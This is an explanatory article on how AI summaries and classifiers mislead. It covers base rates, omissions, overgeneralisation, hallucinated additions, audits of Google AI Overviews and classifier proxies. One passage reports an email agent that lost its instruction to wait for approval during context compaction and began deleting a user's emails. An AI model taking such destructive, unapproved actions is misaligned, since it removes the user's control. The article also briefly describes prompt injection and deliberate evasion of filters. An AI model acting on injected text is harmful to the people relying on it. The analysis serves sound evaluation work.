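# How automated summaries and classifiers mislead, by accident and under attack

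## What do automated summaries and classifiers do, and what do they leave out?

An information-reduction tool is software that replaces a large body of material with something shorter, such as a summary, a label or a score. Two widely used kinds are classifiers and summarisers. A classifier assigns each item to a category, such as spam or not spam. A summariser writes a short account of a longer source, and today it is usually a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it). Both save reading time by discarding most of their input, so anyone who acts on the result depends on the tool having kept what matters. Sometimes the tool leaves out something important, either by accident or because somebody wrote the input to make it fail.

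People adopt these tools because they have more material than they can read. Jimmy Lin's encyclopedia entry *Summarization* (2009) traces the revival of summarisation research in the 1990s to the spread of electronic text and the web. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a classifier over about 2 million messages a month from people who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, to flag those that may indicate a risk of harm. Staff used to add the flags by hand, which took over 24 hours, according to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* (2025). A second DWP tool reads about 25,000 letters a day and lists people who may need urgent help, according to *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025). In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses a language model to write a short summary of each web tip for its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, and recommend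 a case category. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* (2025) says the department adopted the model because manual review was slow.

### From an item to a score to a label

A classifier turns an item into a number, then uses a rule to turn that number into a label. DWP's message tool, for example, searches each message for particular words and phrases, gives each one it finds a weight, and combines the results into a probability that the message is urgent, a method called logistic regression. If the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, a red flag appears on the case manager's screen. The weights come from past messages. DWP developed the model on 53,635 messages that specialist staff had marked as urgent and about 5.4 million that they had not. More recent classifiers process whole passages with a neural network instead of using a word list, but they too usually produce a score and compare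 it with a threshold.

People choose the threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* (2025) gives the example of two emails that a spam filter has scored at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. A higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more misses, so whoever sets it decides which kind of error other people will face more often. That choice may depend on how many reviewers are available. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a body for people who enforce the rules of online platforms, describes a system with two thresholds. Software removes posts that score above 0.99, sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer, and leaves up those below 0.8 without review.

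A label doesn't include the reasons for it. TSPA gives the example of a platform that wants the police to act on a death threat. The police need to know what the person wrote or did, and a score above a threshold is of little use to them. Context can also be missing from the model's input. DWP gives its model only the text of the message, which limits how much sensitive information the tool processes, and accepts that some predictions will be wrong as a result.

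### Counting errors at a message desk

Suppose a desk receives 100,000 messages a day, and 100 of them are serious, for example because the writer is in danger and needs a quick reply. The base rate is the share of all items that really belong to the category sought, here 0.1%. Real base rates can be lower. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages to its chatbot contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

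The desk's classifier has a recall of 95%, which means that it flags 95% of the serious messages. Its false positive rate is 2%, which means that it also flags 2% of the harmless ones. One day's work then looks like this:

| | Serious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Cleared | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. Here it is 95 out of 2,093, or about 4.5%, so staff open some 21 harmless messages for every serious one. The classifier isn't broken. Two per cent of a very large number swamps 95% of a small one, as the general formula makes plain:

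precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If one message in ten were serious, the same classifier would have a precision of 84%. If a vendor tested it on equal numbers of serious and harmless messages, its precision would be 98%. A precision figure therefore means little to a buyer who doesn't know the base rate. DWP reports a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% for 2024, and says low precision is expected for such a rare outcome. At those rates, about 85 of every 100 flagged messages are not urgent, and about one in five urgent messages is not flagged.

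Overall accuracy, the share of all items that get the right label, is misleading here because a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, higher than the desk's classifier at 98.0%. For this reason, Google advises developers to avoid the measure when the category they are looking for is rare.

The 97,907 unflagged messages form the cleared pile, which people normally never read. Skipping it saves time, since staff open 2,093 messages instead of 100,000, but it also contains the five missed serious messages. DWP staff still work through unflagged messages as part of their normal work, so a serious message missed there gets a late reply, whereas a desk that reads only flagged messages would never reply to it.

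### How a language model writes a summary

Jimmy Lin distinguishes extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the source, from abstractive ones, which consist of new text. Language models mostly write abstractive summaries. They generate the text one word or fragment at a time, computing at each step which continuations are likely given the source and the words so far. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the summary matches the source, so the summary can omit or alter information from the source, or add information that isn't there.

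Suppose a customer writes to the desk to give her new address and ask for a form, and ends by saying that she hasn't eaten since Tuesday and won't be needing the money much longer. The summary "Customer gives new address and requests form" omits the ending. "Customer no longer needs payments" changes its meaning. "Customer has spoken to her doctor" adds something she didn't write.

Researchers call such additions hallucinations. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) reports that abstractive summaries are more prone to them than extractive ones, because paraphrase can introduce false information, and that they occur less often when a model only has to pick from a fixed list of answers. Extractive summaries can also mislead. Jimmy Lin points out that a copied sentence may contain a pronoun whose referent is missing from the summary, and the reader then attributes "he refused"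 to the wrong man.

Every summary leaves things out, so "omission" here means failing to mention something in the source that the reader needed. What a reader needs depends on the summary's purpose. Some summaries help people decide what to read in full, and others replace the full text. DHS presents its tip summaries as an overview that analysts see before they review the details, but if an analyst in a hurry stops there, the summary replaces the full tip.

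In clinical summaries, at least, omissions seem to be more common than hallucinations. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, cite a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations across 147 AI-written chart summaries. Readers can easily overlook such gaps when a summary is well written. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked people to rate summaries written by humans and by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. The raters found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but scored GPT and Claude higher on coherence.

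### When a summary feeds a label

Many systems combine summaries with classifiers. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on a user's earlier conversations that help ChatGPT judge whether a later request calls for caution. In OpenAI's tests of risk that emerges across several conversations, its updates raised safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% where the danger was to others. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a system that summarises the summaries of users' activity and attaches a harm label, which is used to choose what people review.

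In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that if a language model performs any step of a system, its weaknesses carry through to the final output, however narrow the rest of the system looks.

Suppose the message desk has a language model summarise every message first, and the classifier works only from the summaries. If the summaries leave out the danger in 10 of the 100 serious messages, and the classifier clears those ten, only 90 remain for it to find. At 95% recall it flags 85 or 86 of them, so the desk misses 14 or 15 serious messages a day instead of 5. A test of the classifier alone, on summaries that people had labelled, would still show 95% recall, because "Customer gives new address and requests form" does describe a routine message and the classifier labels it correctly. The error occurred in the summarising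 step, but the original message is cleared along with its summary.

### Why a summary's errors are harder to count

Relins and Birks attribute the difference to how developers build each tool. To train a classifier, developers must first define the task and collect examples with the right answers attached. They can then measure its errors by counting the labels that don't match those answers. Open-ended writing has no right answer set in advance. The same fact can be worded in many valid ways, correct facts can rest on faulty reasoning, and evidence can go missing unnoticed or receive too much weight. As they put it, "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead". The summary about the address and the form is an example, because every word in it is true.

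Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no words in the output to inspect. Their method for detecting omissions doesn't determine which facts to check, so somebody must first pick one. They then change that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how far the model's probability for the unchanged summary falls. A large fall suggests that the summary depends on the fact. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, a single change gave scores between 0.71 and 0.78 with four models, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62 once the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording.

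OmitEHR addresses the harder task of finding what a summary leaves out. Its model learns from past hospital summaries which sentences in a patient's record doctors tended to include, then lists likely important sentences that are missing from an AI-written summary. Two clinicians independently reviewed 250 of these sentences from 25 hospital stays. At least one clinician judged 141 of them to be meaningful omissions, but requiring both to agree cuts the count by about half, to 71. Neither count includes omissions that the tool failed to list. To find those, the clinicians would have had to read entire records, about 580 sentences per stay, which was beyond the study's resources.

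The contrast with labels is less clear than Relins and Birks suggest, though. People have to decide which label is right, and they sometimes get it wrong. DWP's specialist staff looked only at messages that contained certain keywords, so some urgent messages without those words entered the training data as non-urgent. If the department's recall figure is based on similar labels, the true recall is probably lower. Counting errors can also be laborious, even though the person doing it knows what to look for. Someone who reads 1,000 of the desk's cleared messages at random has about a 5% chance of finding even one of the five serious ones.

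People can partly score summaries with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the summary mention the risk of harm?", but the score covers only what is on the list. Average quality ratings don't show what else is missing. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI's safety summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality and 4.93 for relevance to safety, but neither figure shows how many warnings the summaries left out. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed evaluation methods for particular policing tasks.

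### Accident and manipulation

In March 2021 Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours because they had tweeted the word "Memphis". TSPA treats this as a bug that automation spread quickly across the platform. It also describes errors that people cause on purpose. Uploaders change the speed of a soundtrack or scatter glitter over a banned video to escape detection. Spammers post large amounts of useful material containing a word that the filter associates with spam, until the association weakens and their advertisements get through. On Instagram, scammers have filed mass false reports to get accounts suspended, hoping to take over the usernames. Language models have made another attack possible, called prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input works as an instruction instead of as material to process.

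A wrong label looks the same whether it results from an accident or an attack, but measured error rates are less reliable under attack. The desk's 95% recall applies to messages from people who were not trying to get past the classifier, and the five messages it misses happened to use wording that scored low. A sender who learns which words raise the score can leave them out every time. Recall for that sender's messages may be close to zero, while the desk's overall recall barely changes.

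## How do summaries mislead when nobody is attacking them?

Summaries can mislead readers even when everyone involved is honest. A model may drop the words that limit a claim, apply a finding too broadly, give too much weight to the opening of a text, change its tone, or add something that the source doesn't contain. If its output is summarised again, the errors build up. A sender who wants to get a message past a summariser has to learn these same tendencies.

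### Lost qualifiers

A qualifier limits a claim to a group, a place, a period or a degree of confidence. It is easy to cut because it takes only a few words and the sentence reads well without it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, gives an invented example from finance. In the source text, adoption of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in the third quarter of 2025. A summariser might shorten this to "digital advisory adoption rose 12%". The number is right, but a bank that reads only the short version may expect the same growth in Europe.

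Summaries can drop words that express doubt in the same way, so that "the drug may reduce relapses" becomes "the drug reduces relapses". Some sources already use fewer of these words. In *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers, words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words of abstract, once language models were in wide use. Assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" stayed level. This is consistent with authors using language models to edit their prose, but the comparison is between periods, so a change of fashion in the field could explain part of the drop.

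Models also leave out facts, even when they invent almost nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares four models' answers about papers on microbes and cancer with answers from experts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers with no hallucinations or distortions. But GPT-5 left out something the experts had included in 67 of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 68. These counts overstate harmful omissions, because readers don't need every point an expert mentions. The models tended to omit the same information, so a second model would recover little of what the first one missed. Summaries can omit even the central event. In an experiment with accident videos, 19 of 20 summaries left out the collision.

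### Overgeneralisation

Summaries overgeneralise when they state a finding more broadly than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) ran the largest test of this in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek, Llama 3.3 70B and three versions of Claude. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts from a set of 200 in leading science and medical journals, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles from a set of 100.

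Two coders then checked the originals and the summaries for three kinds of broad conclusion, and counted a text as generalised if it contained any of them. The first is the generic, a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second is a finding stated in the present tense, which presents what happened in a trial as what happens in general. The third is advice given where the source only described a result.

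In one of their examples, the abstract of a study on dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, concluded that in young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks and had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26 weeks, and a doctor could read it as a reason to prescribe the drug.

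Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions. When the researchers gave ChatGPT-4o a plain request to summarise them, 65 of the 100 summaries had generalised conclusions, an excess of 45. The table shows the corresponding excess for four models under three prompts: a plain request, a request to work step by step, and a request not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Asked for accuracy |
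|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The study's headline range, overgeneralisation in 26 to 73% of cases, covers the first three rows and isn't typical of all ten models. ChatGPT-4.5 had an excess of 21 with the plain request, and none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

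Across the models, asking for accuracy made summaries worse, raising the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, though they haven't tested that explanation. They tried only one wording, and the odds fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The result is a reason to be wary of relying on such an instruction, but a better one may exist. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, did help. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting.

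The researchers compared AI and human summaries using the 100 full articles, each of which also had an expert summary in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The expert summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. Their odds ratio for generalising, relative to the expert summaries, was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely" in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. That comparison included only 600 of the AI summaries, and an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the share of texts with a feature divided by the share without it. If 30% of the human summaries were generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 68%, a little more than twice the human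 share.

### When is a broader claim an error?

Scientists overgeneralise too. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee notes that experts often extend results from Western samples to all people, and suggests that models learn the habit from their training texts. Peters replies that many of the original articles contained no such claims and the summaries introduced them. The two researchers also suspect that the way companies train chatbots contributes to the problem, because people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, and the model learns to supply them.

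Grawitch's newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science* raises a harder objection. An abstract is among the most cautious parts of a paper, and scientists themselves go well beyond it in their discussion sections. People often read a summary to learn what a finding means, so some broadening may be appropriate. The coding records only that the wording became broader, so it can't distinguish a reasonable inference from an exaggeration.

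The study's own examples support him. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Most readers would have drawn that conclusion from the abstract themselves, but the change of tense counts as an overgeneralisation, just as the dulaglutide summary does. The published rates therefore show how often a summary's wording is broader than the original's. The share of cases that would mislead a doctor must be smaller, and nobody has measured it.

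Grawitch's objection is weaker against the full-article comparison, because the experts there also wrote for readers with practical decisions to make and still kept closer to the source than the models did. Grawitch points out that a digest for clinicians is unusually careful for a summary, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that press officers, who have reasons to exaggerate a result, might do worse.

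Whether the wider wording matters also depends on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople, scientists, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to rate generic claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople took the claims to apply more widely, and found them more credible, than most of the scientists did. The two models rated them higher still. So when a scientist writes a generic sentence with exceptions in mind, readers may not think of those exceptions.

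Companies have since replaced the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, and evidence on the newer ones is thin. Grawitch ran the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations didn't reliably appear. He calls this result anecdotal, and it covers only one article. Liu and colleagues also tested newer models and found that human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, on a five-point scale. They didn't count overgeneralisations separately, so it is unclear whether Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 figures describe current tools.

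### Extra weight on the opening

A product review might open with two paragraphs of praise and close with "I'm sending it back". A summary that reads "Reviewer likes the screen and the price" covers the praise but omits the reviewer's decision to return the product.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models favour the start of a source when summarising electronics reviews and news interviews. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), explains the method. The researchers split each source into thirds and used a program to score how close in meaning the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as favouring the start if the first third scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle third. This happened in 10.12% of cases in the published version,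 averaged over all the models, and in 5.94% in the earlier one, which covered fewer models.

A summary that resembles the opening of a text isn't necessarily misleading, because writers often put their main point first. The test behind these figures also compares the start only with the middle, so it could pass a summary that ignored the end, where the imaginary reviewer put the verdict.

One remedy is to summarise each third of the source separately and join the results. With the model Llama 3 8B, this raised the average similarity between summary and source from 0.843 to 0.910, but it also raised the share of summaries that favoured the start from 7.0% to 15.1%. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* tested 18 remedies and found none that worked in every case. Liu and colleagues found that models follow the order of the source more closely than human writers, who tend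 to rearrange it and so can move a crucial last line to the top.

### Shifted tone

A summary can keep the facts and still change how they sound. "The room was clean, but we barely slept for the noise" might become "Guests praised the clean rooms and mentioned some noise".

Alessa and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the label changed in 26.42% of cases. In one example, a long review of a Samsung tablet, the owner likes the price, the apps and the weight, dislikes the storage, the speakers and the battery, and is returning it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary mentions the customisation and the apps, lists the drawbacks and ends with the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so this counts as a change. But a shopper might reasonably think the summary fair, since the owner was disappointed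 enough to return the tablet. Some of the 26.42% will be similar disagreements about what counts as neutral.

The team also tested the effect on 70 people, who read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the reviews. That is a gap of 32 percentage points, which means summary readers said yes about 60% more often, not 32% as the paper's abstract says.

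The experiment shows that a large change of tone can influence how people spend, at least when the money is imaginary. It is weak evidence about the average summary, because the researchers picked examples with extreme changes, such as negative to positive. In the earlier version of the paper, the most common shift in product reviews was from positive to neutral, which would presumably put buyers off. The models were also mostly small, and the best-known, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already old.

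AI summaries seem to make hotel reviews more positive. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation hosted by the US Federal Trade Commission, reports that they raised the sentiment scores of bad hotels by up to 0.4 and good hotels by 0.2. The uneven increase matters more than the increase itself, because travellers could still rank the hotels if every score rose by the same amount. When the worst hotels gain most, the summaries hide the differences that people read reviews to find.

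Journalists' short accounts can also mislead. Researchers found that models hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about news events from after their training. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly reports that figure as the rate for questions about the products.

### Unsupported additions

Google's AI Overviews are short AI-written answers that appear above the search results, with links to the pages they draw on. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives two examples of claims that the linked pages don't support. One Overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticket site that none of the linked pages mentioned. Another described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but a linked page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit.

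The AXS claim may be true, which makes hallucinations harder to count. A checker who compares a summary only with its source will mark every outside fact as a hallucination, including a helpful explanation of a technical term. Liu and colleagues argue that this is unfair to human writers, who more often add context on purpose, while models more often make things up. In their set of popular accounts of scientific papers, the human texts scored below the models' average when the check used only the source, but their scores recovered when it also used outside knowledge.

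The stricter rule is right for the message desk. "Customer has spoken to her doctor" might be true, but a caseworker would assume the customer had written it and might put off calling her. Somebody can also manipulate a summary by planting a falsehood in the source, which the model may then faithfully repeat.

### Summaries of summaries

Many tools summarise in stages, because the material is too long for a model to read at once or because managers want a digest of the digests. Suppose the desk's first summary of the message about the address reads "Customer gives new address, requests form, mentions money worries". The daily digest reads "Mostly address changes and form requests; a few customers mention money worries". The monthly one reads "Contacts mainly concerned address changes and forms". Each step is a fair account of the one before, but nobody reading the monthly digest would learn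 that customers had money worries, or that the woman hadn't eaten since Tuesday.

If each round of summarizing keeps a given warning 90% of the time, the warning has a 59% chance of surviving five rounds (0.9^5) and a 35% chance of surviving ten. The true decline may be slower, since a warning prominent enough to survive one round is more likely to survive the next. But a model given only the last summary can't restore what an earlier round dropped. Invented details also pass from one summary to the next, where they look like part of the source.

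In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues passed texts through repeated rounds of machine translation and found that distortion accumulated, at a rate that depended on the languages involved. Careful prompting reduced the distortion. Translation, unlike summarizing, isn't meant to shorten a text, so the experiment shows how errors accumulate even when nothing has to be cut.

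Compression can also fail all at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that kept notes on how to carry out computer tasks and rewrote them as it went along. When the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or fragments of words), the model's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had managed without notes. This was a single episode, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. The researchers' remedy was to add and edit separate entries instead of rewriting all the notes.

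AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, have the same problem with their own history. When the record of a task grows too long for the model to take in, the software condenses it, a step known as compaction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described using an agent called OpenClaw on her email. She had told it to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. By her account, the agent lost her instruction in that step and began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. An instruction to wait is easy to lose because it is one line in a long record that is mostly about emails.

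### Audits of tools in use

Xu and colleagues came closer than laboratory tests can to measuring how often people meet these errors in daily life. They ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. A language model split the Overviews into factual claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% failed the check. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

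The audit labels the largest group "omitted", which can be confusing because it means that support for these claims is missing from the cited pages. The claims are unsupported additions by the Overviews. The audit couldn't show what the Overviews left out, because it started from the claims they contained.

The 11% figure is probably too high. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98; the other two verdicts were too favourable to Google. A bigger problem was that the researchers couldn't read social media and video sites, which many Overviews cite. If all the failed claims in those Overviews had support on the unread pages, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them, which made correct forecasts look false. The sample was also skewed towards sport, which made up about half the searches. On health, where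 a mistake could do more harm, 94.8% of claims had support, but only 74 Overviews covered the subject.

The same data give a much worse figure when the unit is the whole answer. Overviews contained 13 claims on average, and 58.1% of Overviews had at least one unsupported claim. If the unsupported claims had been spread at random, the share would have been closer to 78%. Instead they cluster, and in 205 Overviews fewer than half of the claims were supported. The rate per claim may be useful for comparing two systems, but the rate per answer is more useful to a person who reads one answer and acts on it.

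The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Oumi, an AI start-up, tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times* and found 91% of the answers correct. However, the linked pages didn't back up 56% of those correct answers. An answer can also match its source and still be wrong because the source is wrong.

Human judges find more problems when they check for more kinds of fault. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists looked at accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, with serious sourcing problems in 31% and major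 accuracy problems in 20%. An answer could therefore fail because of a missing or misleading citation even if its facts were right. The 45% is the share of answers with any of several faults, so it doesn't conflict with the 11% for AI Overviews, which is the share of single claims with one kind of fault.

A summarizer's error rate can look small when it is measured per sentence, even if many of the summaries contain an error. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 450 AI-written notes against transcripts of consultations. They found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, or 1.47%, which is enough to put one in 42% of the notes if no note had two. The omission rate was 3.45%, but that is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, so the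 two percentages can't be compared directly. The clinicians rated 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Omissions still accounted for more of the major errors because there were so many more of them.

### Who answers for a false summary

Google's AI Overviews associated two local publishers with scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. None of the linked pages made that connection. In a ruling dated 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich considered whether readers should be expected to catch such errors themselves, and issued a temporary injunction barring Google from spreading the claims, according to The Indian Express article *Why a new court ruling against Google's AI Overviews could have far-reaching effects*.

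German case law limits search engines' liability because they only point to what others have published. The Decoder reports that the court held this protection doesn't cover AI Overviews, because they evaluate and combine material from several sites into new statements, which are Google's own. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that an Overview is understandable by itself and that being able to disprove it through further research doesn't normally remove liability. They compared it to a newspaper teaser, for which a publisher is liable even if readers never open the article. Google said it would appeal, according to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026.

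## How do classifiers mislead when nobody is attacking them?

A classifier may give only a one-word label, such as "urgent" or "gun", which looks the same whether it is right or wrong and gives the reader less to check against the source than a summary does. The label doesn't show whether the case was close to the threshold. If the classifier is looking for something very rare, most of its flags may be false. It may also have learned to recognise something that often accompanies its target rather than the target itself. It may perform well on average but badly for one group, or the incoming material may have changed since it was trained.

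### What a threshold hides

Suppose the message desk sets its threshold at 0.5. A message that scores 0.49 is cleared just like one that scores 0.02, although one more worried phrase might have given the first message a red flag. The model's scores show this difference, but the labels don't.

Showing staff the score would restore the difference, but scores are easy to misread. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a message is serious only if the developers have checked the scores against real outcomes, in material where serious messages are as common as they are at the desk. If they trained the desk's model on equal numbers of serious and harmless messages, and nine in ten of those that scored 0.9 were serious, that score is nine times as common among serious messages as among harmless ones. But the desk receives 999 harmless messages for every serious one, so for every 9 serious messages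 with that score there will be 999 harmless ones. The chance that a message scoring 0.9 is serious is about 0.9%.

### Rare events and false alarms

On an ordinary day, about 4.5% of the desk's flags are right. Suppose a payment run fails and serious messages rise from 100 to 1,000, while the total stays at 100,000 and the classifier keeps its 95% recall and 2% false positive rate.

| | Ordinary day | Crisis day |
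|---|---|---|
| Serious messages | 100 | 1,000 |
| Serious messages flagged | 95 | 950 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1,998 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 4.5% | 32.4% |
| Serious messages missed | 5 | 50 |

Precision rises sevenfold, although the classifier is only as good as before. A manager who tracks only precision would think the tool had improved, even though it missed ten times as many people in danger that day. To reach 32.4% precision on an ordinary day, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.2%, a tenth of its present level.

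Schools that screen for weapons have a far lower base rate. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that scanners made by Evolv process 14,000 entries each morning at 27 high schools in Baltimore. About 30% of entries, or some 4,200 a day, trigger an alert, nearly always because of something like a laptop or a drink container. The school system said the scanners detected no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next. Even with a false positive rate of 2%, staff would have faced 280 alerts a day, almost all of them false.

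A school official suggested that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons. If so, their success lowers their precision, because fewer weapons pass through them. But precision would also fall if the scanners missed weapons. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv's scanners had failed several times to detect weapons in schools, in a case that ended in a settlement.

### Learning the wrong signal

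TSPA gives the example of a filter for one type of email spam. The biggest producer of that spam tends to use the same format for its email addresses, so the model learns to treat the format as a strong sign of spam. The format is a proxy, a feature that correlates with the label but doesn't make it true. The filter works until the spammer changes addresses, and in the meantime it may block innocent people whose addresses look similar.

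Ordinary testing often fails to expose a proxy because developers usually test a model on examples set aside from the training data, where the same coincidence holds. If most of the serious messages in the desk's data arrived at night, a model that gave weight to the hour would do well in the test but later give too low a score to a customer in danger who wrote at noon. Developers can look for such problems by measuring which words, or which parts of an image, influence the score most. The reasons for a complex model's scores are harder to extract, but TSPA notes that a simpler model may perform less well.

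Words can be a poor guide to meaning. The name of the French town of Bitche isn't profane in French, but a model trained mostly on data from English-speaking users may treat it as profanity. Subject matter can also mislead a classifier. YouTube's 2019 policy on Nazi content also led to the removal of historical and educational videos.

### A good average can hide a badly served group

People who write about the hate speech they receive use much of the same vocabulary as those who abuse them. TSPA points out that classification errors can therefore disproportionately affect the groups that such speech targets. Error rates also differ by language, because developers have more data and more people to check results in English than in most other languages. In 2021, Twitter ran a contest to find bias in the software that cropped users' photos. Independent researchers found that the software was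 more likely to centre Latin letters and to crop out scripts such as Arabic and Cyrillic.

An overall figure can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 90 of the desk's 100 serious messages are in English and 10 are in Polish. If the classifier catches 89 of the English messages and 6 of the Polish ones, its overall recall is 95%, but its recall is about 99% for English and 60% for Polish. Polish messages make up a tenth of the serious messages but four of the five that the classifier misses.

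Reporting recall separately for each language would reveal the gap, but small groups have few cases to measure. If the classifier catches 6 out of 10 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 26% to 88%. The desk would need to collect and label Polish messages for weeks to get a much better estimate. It would also have to think of checking Polish, and the badly served group might instead be people who write very short messages or joke about their troubles.

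### When the incoming material changes

A model learns from past examples, so its performance can decline as new material becomes less like them, which is called drift. TSPA says drift is inevitable with spam, hate speech and misinformation because they change often, so platforms must monitor and retrain their models. Drift can also happen when nobody is trying to evade the filter, such as when customers adopt new slang or a new benefit brings in people with different problems.

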